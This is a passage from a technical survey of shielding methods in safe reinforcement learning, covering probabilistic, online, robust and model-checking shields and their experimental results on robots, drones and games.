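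Training can also steer the policy towards dangers that the monitor misses, as it did in Road Runner. If the monitor blocks a harmless action, the mistake tends to last, because the system never observes what the action would have done.

Saunders and colleagues propose bringing the human supervisor back whenever the agent's behaviour starts to change. If the agent has become more careful, each new round of labelling takes longer than the last, for the same reason that the 110-day estimate was so high.

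A more cautious threshold needs no extra labels but blocks more safe actions. Shithil and Liu treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous, which adds caution where the monitor is least reliable. In their USB task, adding uncertainty to the rule cut unsafe events by about half and raised the success rate by 17 percentage points. But a learner sometimes has to enter unfamiliar situations to improve, and a monitor that always prevents this never gets the examples that would make it more confident.

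Conformal thresholds depend on new runs resembling the recorded ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that runs can change for ordinary reasons, such as worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior, and recommends recalibrating the thresholds during long deployments. Updating the policy can also make new runs differ, so a policy that changes every day would need a fresh set of recorded runs every day. FIPER used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

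The engineer can also prepare the monitor for changes in advance. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added runs with extra objects on the table, different backgrounds and reworded instructions to the data for a monitor like SAFE's. This improved its predictions under new conditions in simulation and on real robots, but the gains varied and can be hard to interpret. On a real robot running a policy called π0, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over nine threshold settings. But more than half the test runs failed, so a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. With a second policy, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that the extra runs take time to collect, that the monitor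 may still fail under changes nobody anticipated, and that the added data does not restore the formal guarantee.

The experiments on FIPER, SAFE and SAFECAST kept the robot's policy fixed during monitoring. They tested the effect of changes in the surroundings, but not how long a monitor would stay accurate if the policy were still learning. SMARLA's agents had also finished training. Its monitor might be especially sensitive to further learning, since every update to the agent changes the reward estimates that the monitor uses as input.

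Recovery RL keeps the monitor up to date by training the critic and the recovery policy on new experience as the task policy learns. Li and colleagues froze theirs because they had too little failure data to update the recovery policy safely. New examples of failure come mostly from dangers that the monitor missed or the recovery policy could not avert, so a more effective shield has fewer of them to learn from.

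## Accepting a small risk and looking a limited distance ahead (from 2018)

A designer who has a model of the environment can calculate danger instead of estimating it from examples, as a learned monitor does. Since 2015, researchers have used such models to compute absolute shields, which forbid every action that could lead to failure, however unlikely. When outcomes depend on chance, an absolute shield may forbid nearly every action. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested one in a simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit. It allowed only 2% of the actions of an agent trained to maximise its reward without regard to safety.

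Sometimes no action is absolutely safe, for example because a sensor or motor may fail. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a model without such failures is too optimistic, while a worst-case model is too pessimistic to be useful. If the model instead gives each failure a probability, the shield can limit the total risk.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields of this kind. One of its examples is a self-driving taxi whose safety rule limits the probability of a collision to 0.5%.

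### Calculating the risk of an action

Let x(s, h) be the lowest probability of failure within h steps that any policy can achieve from state s. If s is already a failure, x is 1. For any other state, x(s, 0) = 0 and

x(s, h) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1),

where the sum covers all possible next states s′. The risk of an action a is the sum for that action alone. It is the probability of failure within h steps if the agent takes a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The computer starts with h = 1 and works upwards, and the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps.

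Suppose a drone can take a shortcut through an alley two cells long. Each move it makes inside the alley carries a 5% chance that the wind blows it into a wall, and outside the alley it is safe. From the first cell, turning back has a risk of 0.05, while flying on has a risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975 because the drone needs another move to get out. Entering the alley has a risk of only 0.05, because the risk is calculated as if the drone will turn back at once. With a limit of 0.05, the shield would therefore let the drone enter the alley and then make it turn back. With a limit of 0.1, the drone could fly through.

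Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest alternative instead of using a fixed limit. Their shield allows action a if

δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, so the drone in the first cell may fly on (0.5 × 0.0975 is just under 0.05). With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing.

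This rule always leaves the agent at least one action, even in a state where every action is dangerous. A fixed limit needs a fallback for such states. But wherever a risk-free action exists, the relative rule blocks every action that carries any risk, for any δ above zero. It would never let the drone into the alley, since flying around the alley carries no risk.

The limit on the number of steps, called the horizon, matters because small risks accumulate. If every step carries an unavoidable 0.1% risk, the probability of failure is 2% over 20 steps and more than 99% over 5,000. With no horizon, a shield for such a system would be almost as strict as an absolute one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests choosing the horizon from the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

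Jansen and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities from how often other robots or game characters took each turning, given roughly where the agent was (near or far, north or south). They left out the rewards to keep the model small. If the agent earns a reward the first time it uses each corridor, a full model has to record which of n corridors it has used, which multiplies the number of states by 2ⁿ. The safety models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. In Pac-Man and in a simulated warehouse, shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes than unshielded ones.

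### What the agent gains from a little risk

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how different risk limits affect a drone that has to deliver a package without hitting a building. Each cell of the map has its own wind direction, and at each step there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes the drone in that direction. The shields look 20 steps ahead and limit the risk to 0, 0.03 or 0.05.

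Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, which had a relatively high crash risk. With a risk limit of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With a limit of zero, it had to fly around the buildings, which lowered its final reward. Stricter limits reduced crashes during training. But the agents allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one with a limit of zero, because a moderate limit removed the worst routes from the search and kept the good ones.

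Pranger and Könighofer obtained similar results in 2026 in MiniGrid, a widely used collection of simple grid worlds. In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping north or south depending on the tilt of the tile. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava. Shields with limits of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the agent away from the lava, and it earned high rewards early with only a few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. These shields had no limit on how far they looked ahead, which can work here because an agent that leaves the slippery tiles is no longer at risk, so the danger does not build up indefinitely.

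In another test, a second character patrolled the grid and could catch the agent. Pranger and Könighofer used a risk limit of zero and a model in which the character could move as a hostile opponent would. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture reliably. A limit of zero was practical because the agent could always escape the character, whereas it could not always avoid the effects of wind or ice.

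### Computing the risk on the way to the next decision

A table of risks for every state can take a long time to compute. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) proposed calculating the risks while the agent runs. A service robot in a corridor, for example, has nothing to decide until it reaches the next junction. While the robot drives there, the shield builds a small model of what could happen around that junction, including everything other robots might do, and calculates the risk of each exit. If another robot commits to a direction and there is time left, the shield repeats the calculation with fewer possibilities.

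*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before its opponent does, and can also win by cutting the opponent off. The shield had to prevent collisions. Its computation always took under a second when it looked up to 17 steps ahead. At 20 steps the worst case was about 3 seconds, and at close to 30 steps the average was more than 10 seconds, because the time grows exponentially with the horizon. Making the snakes longer hardly affected the computation time, although it greatly increases the number of positions in the game. By comparison, Jansen and colleagues had needed about six hours to compute a full table in advance for a similar game with a horizon of 10.

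A simple Q-learning agent whose shield had a horizon of 15 never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield, while an agent that trained and played without one won 54.

Könighofer and colleagues then tried a neural network agent that earned points for cutting off its opponent, which requires dangerous manoeuvres. Some versions also lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. After training, each version played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield that limited the risk to 0.01.

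| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Limit 0.01, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Limit 0.01, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Limit 0.5, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well and never lost through a collision. Without it, the agents trained with a shield did worse than the one trained without. The penalty reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may be harder to learn from because it applies to actions that might cause a collision several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent loses points when it crashes. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

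Online shielding suits systems that have time between decisions. The calculation has no guaranteed maximum duration, so the agent must be able to wait if the shield has not finished. If the agent has to decide at every step, there may be no time to calculate anything.

### Looking ahead with a simulator

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, applied limited lookahead to games for which nobody has a model of the rules, using the emulator that runs each game as the model. Before each action, their shield runs the game a few steps forward from the current state, tries the possible continuations and marks each as safe or unsafe. It then executes the action the agent rates highest among those whose continuations are all safe.

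The researchers wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, from never losing a life to never letting a gun overheat. They tested agents trained with five leading algorithms. All the agents violated 24 of the properties, including some that people would find easy, and only 4 properties held for every agent. Looking three steps ahead was enough to prevent all violations of the properties that the researchers considered simple. In Assault, for example, the gun overheats if the player fires too often, and holding fire one frame earlier always prevents it.

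Looking further ahead quickly takes too much computation. An Atari player has up to 18 actions at each step, which makes up to 5,832 sequences of three actions and about 3.6 trillion of ten. In Bowling, the ball may miss all the pins hundreds of frames after the player releases it. A shield that looks three steps ahead could detect the miss only when it was too late to prevent.

The same problem can affect any shield with a horizon. If the shield of a car travelling at 20 m/s looks only 3 seconds ahead, it will treat a distance of 38 metres as safe, because the car covers 37.5 metres in 3 seconds of braking at 5 m/s². But the car is then still moving at 5 m/s and needs another 2.5 metres to stop, with only half a metre left. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filter avoids this by requiring every plan to end in a state where the system can remain safe. Könighofer and colleagues do not require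 this. They recommend a horizon longer than the distance between two decisions, and acknowledge that the agent may still reach a state where every action is dangerous.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses a learned model of the game in place of the emulator and adds safety critics, which estimate the danger after the simulated steps end. The critics extend the lookahead with little extra computation, but the shield depends on the accuracy of both the model and the critics.

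### Small risks that add up

Even if a shield calculates risk correctly over a long enough horizon, it may not keep a whole run within the limit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the probability of failure within four steps must not exceed 10%. At each step, the agent chooses between action A, which never fails, and action B, which fails 10% of the time. Any policy that chooses B at most once obeys the rule. But the shield calculates each risk as if the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, so it allows B at every step. An agent that chooses B all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

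The shield could forbid B entirely, but in other environments a rule that strict would leave the agent with no actions. It could also forbid B after the agent has used it. The article instead accepts the flaw, because a shield with a memory restricts the agent for risks it has already survived and is harder to compute. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable.

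A designer can instead divide the total risk among the steps. *RECREG* proves that if the limits for the steps add up to at most ε, and the backup policy alone would also keep the risk within ε, the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. For a run of 20 steps and a total of 0.1, each step could have a limit of 0.005. In an endless run the limits have to shrink, for example from 0.05 to 0.025, then 0.0125 and so on. By the tenth step the limit would be below 0.0001, and the shield would allow almost no risk from then on.

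*ProSh* (2025) describes a shield that tracks a risk budget and adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions to stay within it. The shield gets its risk estimates from a learned critic, so the actual risk can exceed the budget by up to γΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's error and γ is the discount factor for future failures. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 allows an excess of about 0.1, so a strict budget is useful only if the critic is very accurate.

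### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Absolute shields make every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can guarantee both when the permitted probability of failure is strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem covers shields with perfect memory, which can use the policy's present choice and everything that has happened in the run so far, including the probabilities with which the policy chose its actions.

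Their example has five states: a start, a left room, a right room, success and failure. From the start state, the agent moves at random to one of the rooms, each with probability 0.5. In each room, the agent can take a careful action, which leads to success, or a reckless one, which leads to failure. The permitted probability of failure is 0.5.

An agent that is reckless in only one room, left or right, fails half the time, which is within the limit. An agent that is reckless in both rooms always fails. Now suppose some shield has both guarantees.

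1. An agent arrives in the left room and proposes the reckless action. Nothing in the history shows what it would have done in the right room.
2. If the shield changes the action, it interferes with the agent that is reckless only on the left, which is a safe policy. The shield must therefore let the action through.
3. For the same reason, it must let the reckless action through in the right room.
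4. The agent that is reckless in both rooms then always fails, so the shield does not make every policy safe. This contradicts the assumption.

The argument works for other limits if the start can also lead directly to success or failure. For a limit of 0.1, the agent could go to each room with probability 0.05, directly to failure with probability 0.05, and directly to success with probability 0.85. The total probability of failure is then 0.1 if the agent is reckless in one room, which is within the limit, and 0.15 if it is reckless in both, which exceeds it. In the original example, the conflict disappears if the limit is zero, because being reckless in even one room is then unsafe, so the shield can block the reckless action in both.

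A policy's probability of failure depends on everything it might do, but a shield has only the record of what it did. The theorem would not apply to a shield that could inspect the whole policy in advance, since that shield could calculate the total risk and leave every safe policy alone. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield, for models with uncertain probabilities, that admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This result and the theorem can both be correct only if that shield uses more information than the history and the present choice, or if "admits" has a different meaning in that paper.

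### Choosing which guarantee to weaken

Heck and colleagues propose several replacements, which differ in how they treat the parts of the policy that the run has not revealed.

The optimistic shield calculates risk as if the policy made the safest choice everywhere else. At each step, it multiplies the probability of having reached that point by the risk the policy's choice adds over the safest choice. It sums these products and intervenes when the total would exceed the permitted failure probability minus the lowest failure probability achievable from the start. In either room, left or right, the reckless action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is exactly the limit. The shield therefore never blocks a safe policy, but it also lets through the agent that always fails.

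The pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the policy made the most dangerous choice everywhere else, and allows a risky action only after the policy has acted safely enough to offset that assumed risk. In the example, it blocks the reckless action in both rooms. This makes every policy safe, but it also interferes with many that were already safe. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed practically the same actions as an absolute shield.

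A saturated shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. One such shield permits the reckless action on the left and forbids it on the right. Another does the opposite, and a third lets the agent be reckless with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right, since 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. None of the three is best in general, because each allows policies that the others block. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof gives no way to construct one for models with loops.

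They approach one step by step instead. The designer starts with the shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a record of what the agent has tried to do. For each choice in the record, the computer calculates how often the most dangerous policy would fail if the shield allowed that choice too. If the result is within the limit, the shield allows the choice from then on; otherwise, the shield keeps blocking it. The final shield depends on the order of the record. If the reckless action on the left comes first, the shield will allow it and permanently block the one on the right.

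### Updating between episodes but not between steps

The designer can build such a shield while the agent is running, without an existing record. This online version blocks each unfamiliar risky choice during the first episode (one complete run) in which it occurs. After the episode, it adds the choices that fit within the limit and allows them from the next episode on.

Updating the shield at every step is unsafe, although it seems more efficient because it could allow a choice immediately. If the agent enters the left room, the shield would allow the reckless action there, since allowing it on the left alone keeps the risk at 0.5. If the agent enters the right room instead, the shield would allow the reckless action there for the same reason. Every shield in this procedure is safe when used for a whole run, yet an agent that is reckless in both rooms fails every time, because the choice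 of shield depends on which room the agent has entered. Updating between episodes avoids this problem because the shield is set before the room is randomly selected, so the same shield applies to both rooms.

### How much freedom the new shields leave

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the slippery corridor, two drone deliveries and a power-management task in which a device must serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. Each episode had 50 steps. Each entry in the table gives the probability of failure for a greedy agent that ignores safety, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

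| Test and permitted probability | No shield | Absolute | Older rule, additive version | Optimistic | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.101; 21% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management, 0.01 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.165; 100% | 0.010; 79% |
| Small drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.242; 100% | 0.160; 54% |
| Large drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.586; 97% | 0.197; 73% |

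The figures for the optimistic and online shields come from simulations, so differences of a thousandth or two are not meaningful. The additive version of the older rule limits the difference in risk between an action and the safest one, rather than the ratio. Jansen and colleagues' original rule behaved exactly like the absolute shield because every test had a policy with no risk.

In the power-management test, the agent failed as often with the additive rule as with no shield. The online shield kept the risk of failure at the permitted 0.01, but allowed only slightly more actions than the absolute shield (79% against 77%). In the large drone delivery test, it allowed far more (73% against 16%). The additive rule allowed even more there and stayed within the limit, but a designer could not have relied on that, given its results in the other tests.

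The online shield helps less when an agent rarely repeats itself. When an agent moved at random in the small drone delivery, the online shield allowed 72% of actions, the same as the absolute shield, even with a limit of 0.2. It treats each different history as a separate situation, and random movement produces a new history almost every time. Heck and colleagues also built a version that uses only the present state, so each decision applies more widely. This version allowed 81% of the random agent's actions, but it allowed no more than the absolute shield for the greedy agent in the large delivery, because whether an action was acceptable there depended on the risks already taken.

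The online shield was fast enough for many uses, handling at least 700 decisions a second on one processor core, including the simulation. The largest model had about 87,000 states. The shields built from recordings usually came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps. All of these shields need a complete and correct model.

A limit on the risk of failure per episode still permits many failures over long training. With a limit of 0.01, an agent that trains for 20,000 episodes may fail about 200 times. That is acceptable if failure means a flat battery but not if it means a crashed aircraft, so the designer has to set the limit with the number of episodes in mind.

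The agents in these tests had fixed policies. The online shield would also keep a learning agent within the limit, because the guarantee covers every policy. But the histories it stores include the exact probabilities the policy assigned to actions, and every policy update changes those probabilities. Choices the shield had already accepted might then no longer match the stored histories, so the shield could remain almost as strict as an absolute shield until the policy stopped changing.

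## When the model is unknown, wrong or only partly visible (from 2018)

A shield computed from a model makes an agent's decisions safe only "within the assumed model", as Heck and colleagues put it. The worst mistake is to mark a dangerous state as harmless, because the shield will then let the agent enter it.

Suppose a warehouse robot's map shows the edge of a loading dock as ordinary floor. The shield predicts no failure there and lets the robot drive off the edge, even if the rest of its calculation is correct. If the map instead marks floor as an edge, the robot only has to take a detour.

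A correct model doesn't help if the shield receives the wrong state. If a car needs 40 metres to stop and an obstacle is 38 metres away, the brakes can no longer prevent a collision. But if the camera system reports the distance as 43 metres, the shield lets the car hold its speed. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes learning only from hand-crafted state descriptions as a major drawback of earlier methods with formal guarantees. Its method aims to let the agent learn from images while keeping exploration provably safe, but the shield must still extract obstacle positions from those images.

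### Checking the model at every step

In 2018, Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* proposed checking during operation whether the model still fits. Their method, justified speculative control, starts from a computer-checked proof about a model that combines a controller's discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proved controller permits a set of actions in each state, and the learner still has to find the best one.

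A software tool derives two monitors from the proof. The controller monitor checks whether the proof permits an action. The model monitor checks whether the last change of state could have come from the model. At each step:

1. The model monitor compares the previous state, the action taken and the present state with the model's equations.
2. If they fit, the learner chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
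3. If they do not fit, the learner may choose any action.

For example, if a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the model predicts a speed of 19.5 m/s. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the speed will be 19.6 m/s, and the model monitor reports a mismatch. The monitor would need some tolerance for measurement noise, but not so much that it fails to detect the wet road.

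Fulton and Platzer argue for lifting the restrictions when the model fails, because the list of safe actions comes from the model and is then no longer reliable. The list might even exclude the only action that would help. For example, a driver in a skid may have to steer towards the side of the road, which a list based on a model without skids could exclude. A cautious designer might prefer to hand control to a backup controller, but a proof that the backup works usually relies on the same model.

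Fulton and Platzer prove that the learner reaches only safe states, even during training, as long as the environment matches the model. They tested this with a simulated car that had to follow another car without hitting it or losing track of it. In some tests, a disturbance missing from the model had a 5% chance of shifting the distance between the cars by two units. They trained each policy for 100,000 steps, then ran it from 12,848 starting states.

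| Environment | Learner | Crashed | Lost the leading car | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | With the monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With disturbances | With the monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With disturbances | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors removed the crashes, but the car still lost the leader from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer attribute the five crashes to the disturbances. The model monitor detects a mismatch only after it happens, which is too late if the first mismatch causes the crash.

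In a variant, the learner earned a reward for returning to situations that the model describes. This reduced crashes from 41 to 34 when the chance of disturbance was 50%, and from 3 to 2 when it was 5%. These differences are small, and Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary.

A follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), covers cases where no single model is known to be correct. If a designer has several candidate models, the shield can allow only actions that are safe under all of them and drop a model when an observation contradicts it. A car might start with one model for dry roads and one for wet roads, and allow for the longer stopping distance until it has tested its brakes.

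### Proofs with unknown quantities

A short list of models poorly describes a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as the strength of a worn brake. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) leave such quantities as symbols in the safety proof, and the system fills in bounds on them as it runs. The proof holds for any true bounds, so nobody has to repeat it when the bounds improve.

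One of the paper's examples is a train that must stop before a given point on the track. The learner commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield assumes the weakest braking its bounds allow, which is the lower bound on θ times the full braking command, minus the upper bound on φ.

Suppose the full braking command is 1 m/s² and the first bounds are θ ≥ 0.8 and φ ≤ 0.3. The guaranteed braking is then only 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 m/s², and the train needs 900 metres to stop from 30 m/s. If later measurements tighten the bounds to θ ≥ 0.95 and φ ≤ 0.05, the guaranteed braking rises to 0.9 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 500 metres. The designer also has to prove that tightening the bounds never makes a state unsafe that the shield had treated as safe. That is true here because tighter bounds can only increase the guaranteed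 braking.

In a second version, the slope of the track is unknown and varies from place to place. A measurement at one point can bound the slope's effect elsewhere if the designer knows how quickly that effect can change. If it changes by at most 0.001 m/s² per metre, the shield can add 0.05 m/s² to a measurement taken 50 metres back to get a bound for the present position.

The shield must also allow for noise. Suppose each measurement has a random error with standard deviation 0.1 m/s², and the probability that the bound is wrong may be at most one in 100 million. The shield must then add 0.56 m/s² to a single measurement, but only 0.11 m/s² to the average of 25. Averaging more measurements, however, means including some from farther away, which need a larger allowance for changes in slope. A second policy, which the agent can learn along with its driving, decides how to weight the measurements.

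Each new bound uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. With a budget of one in a million, the shield could make 100 updates that each use one in 100 million. After that the bounds stop improving, but the learner can keep training under the existing bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget, however long it lasts. The risk comes only from learning a false bound, and a true bound on a fixed quantity stays true, so the risk does not build up with every step as it can with a probabilistic shield.

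The proof requires the agent to choose its measurements without seeing their values. Otherwise, an agent rewarded for speed could learn to keep the measurements that make the brakes look strong. If each measurement has a 1% chance of producing a false bound, an agent that picks the most favorable of 100 independent measurements has a 63% chance of getting one. Feng and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives the desired result. They also forbid reusing a measurement in another control cycle, because the agent's next state may already depend on what it measured.

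The guarantee still depends on the form of the model. If the brakes weaken during the run, θ is no longer constant, and the shield would keep using old bounds that may now be false. An expert also has to write the model and find a condition that every permitted action preserves. Software can complete many of the resulting proofs, but others need human help.

### Learning the probabilities

In a world of discrete states, the designer may not know how likely each transition is. One solution is to learn an automaton during training. A program groups recorded histories that tend to continue similarly into a single state, counts the transitions between states, and recomputes the shield as the records grow. Another solution is to train a neural network that compresses each observation into a short code, called a latent representation, and to predict danger from that code.

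Both kinds of model can leave out a rare danger. The automaton has no transition for an accident that has not happened yet, and the network may encode a safe and a dangerous situation the same way. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that shields based on learned models generally have no guarantee for a limited amount of data.

Even a simple count can mislead. If flying into an alley carries a 5% risk of a crash, a drone that tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of never crashing. A shield that uses the observed frequency would then treat the alley as free of risk. The robust shield uses a range of probabilities instead:

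1. A simulator tries every action in every state many times. In the experiments, the number of tries ranged from 10 to 20,000.
2. For each transition, a standard statistical formula gives an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, no crashes in 20 tries gives an interval from 0 to 17%, and 50 crashes in 1,000 tries gives one from 3.7% to 6.5%.
3. The designer divides the permitted error among the intervals. For 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 transitions, each interval may be wrong with a probability of only 0.00005, so each has to be wider than in step 2.
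4. The computer calculates the lowest risk of failure that the agent can guarantee from each state. It treats the probabilities as the choice of an opponent, who picks the worst values that the intervals allow.
5. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the permitted probability of failure. With each action, it declares how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the average of these amounts, under the worst probabilities, is no more than the present budget. No state may receive less than its risk from step 4.

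With 95% confidence, the intervals contain the true values. If they do, every policy the shield accepts fails with at most the permitted probability.

The declared budgets also let this shield accept every safe policy, which Heck and colleagues proved impossible for shields that use only the history and the present choice. In their example with the left and right rooms and a limit of 0.5, an agent that will be reckless only on the left declares a budget of 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. These average 0.5, so the shield accepts them. An agent that will be reckless in both rooms would need a budget of 1 for each, which the shield refuses. The shield can distinguish the two agents because each commits to its budgets before chance selects the room.

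No number of tries can prove that an accident is impossible. The method therefore needs either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability that applies to all of them. If the minimum is 1%, enough tries can make it very unlikely that the simulator has missed a transition.

The researchers compared the robust shield with one based on observed frequencies in six simulated tasks, including a Pac-Man game in which the ghost was allowed to catch the player in at most 5% of episodes. With small and moderate numbers of samples, the frequency-based shield often failed to meet the safety requirement, although its agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement, but their agents earned less at first. With more samples, their rewards approached those of agents whose shield had the true probabilities. In a version of Pac-Man with slippery floors, the intervals from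 the smallest samples were so wide that the computer could not construct a robust shield.

Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and the results are averages over three training runs. One capture in 15 episodes is a rate of 6.7%, so the tests are a crude check on a 5% limit. The proof is better evidence for the robust shield than these tests are.

### Growing a safe set from data

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, learn the safe region itself. They look for a set of states that the agent can stay inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The transition probabilities are unknown, but the method assumes they depend linearly on known features of the state and action, so data from some states can provide information about others.

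The search begins with the set of all states that the safety rule permits. For each state, the computer uses the data to calculate a cautious estimate of the probability of staying in the set, and removes the state if the estimate is too low. It repeats this with the smaller set until no estimate is too low. More data makes the estimates less cautious, so the final set can grow from one update to the next.

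The shield uses the new set only after a separate batch of data confirms it, because the statistical guarantee applies only to a set chosen without reference to the data that test it. Suppose 100 candidate sets are all unsafe, and each independently has a 5% chance of looking safe in a given batch of data. A search through that batch has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that looks safe. In a fresh batch, the chosen set again has only a 5% chance of looking safe.

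Hashimoto and colleagues therefore require the test data to come from independent runs under a fixed policy. The learner must not train on these data, and each update needs a new batch. The fixed policy also must not adapt to the current shield, because that shield was built from the other data, so the test runs need some other protection, such as the original safe set.

They tried the method on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Leaving a given range of positions or speeds counted as unsafe. They trained two learning algorithms 30 times each, with and without the shield.

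| Learner | Runs with no unsafe step: no shield | With shield | Runs that reached the goal: no shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | 9 | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| Sarsa | 9 | 30 | 23 | 20 |

The shield helped one learner reach the goal and slightly hindered the other, perhaps because the car has to approach the limits to gain enough speed. Even with 30 safe runs out of 30, the true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as about 10%. The method divides the car's two variables, position and speed, into a grid, which would become too large for systems with many more variables. Hashimoto and colleagues say the formal guarantee applies to repeated updates during training only if each update has its own independent test data or a further argument is provided.

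### Where the first safe knowledge comes from

A learner with no prior knowledge cannot discover every danger safely. Suppose a robot stands in front of two identical doors, one of which opens onto a stairwell where a fall would destroy it. Before it moves, it has no data to tell the doors apart, so no learning algorithm can guarantee the right choice. The robot needs some prior knowledge, such as a map, a known safe place to wait, or a rule that relates what it can safely observe to what it has not yet tried.

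| Method | What the designer supplies | What data add |
|---|---|---|
| Fulton and Platzer | A proved model | A warning when the model does not fit |
| Feng and colleagues | A proved model with unknown quantities, true first bounds and a description of the noise | Tighter bounds |
| *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | A simulator or earlier recordings, and the possible transitions or their minimum probability | Narrower intervals |
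| Hashimoto and colleagues | A first safe set with its safe actions, and the relevant features | A larger safe set |

Fisac and colleagues' drone started with a deliberately cautious assumption about how large the unknown forces could be. Failure classifiers and safety critics first learn from examples of danger that someone has already caused or recorded.

The initial knowledge can be limited if it includes a rule for extending that knowledge. The train can start with very loose bounds because it can measure its acceleration at low speed and use the result at higher speeds. This inference depends on the assumption that θ and φ are the same at every speed.

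An agent's accidents in a simulator do no harm, but a simulator is also a model and can be wrong. If it shows the loading dock as ordinary floor, the agent will not discover the edge, however many simulated trips it makes.

### When the agent does not know where it is

The shields described so far have access to the current state. Carr and colleagues build shields for agents with only partial information, such as a robot that can detect others only within a short distance. The shield keeps a list of every state the agent might be in. After each action, it works out which states could follow from those on the list, then removes any that do not fit the new observation.

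Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor, each command moves it one or two cells to the right, and cell 5 contains a trap. After one command the robot could be in cell 2 or 3. A second command could take it to cell 3, 4 or 5, so the shield forbids it. But if cell 3 has a lamp that the robot would always detect from that cell, and the robot detects no lamp, it must be in cell 2. The next command can take it only to cell 3 or 4, so the shield allows the move if the robot can still turn back from either cell.

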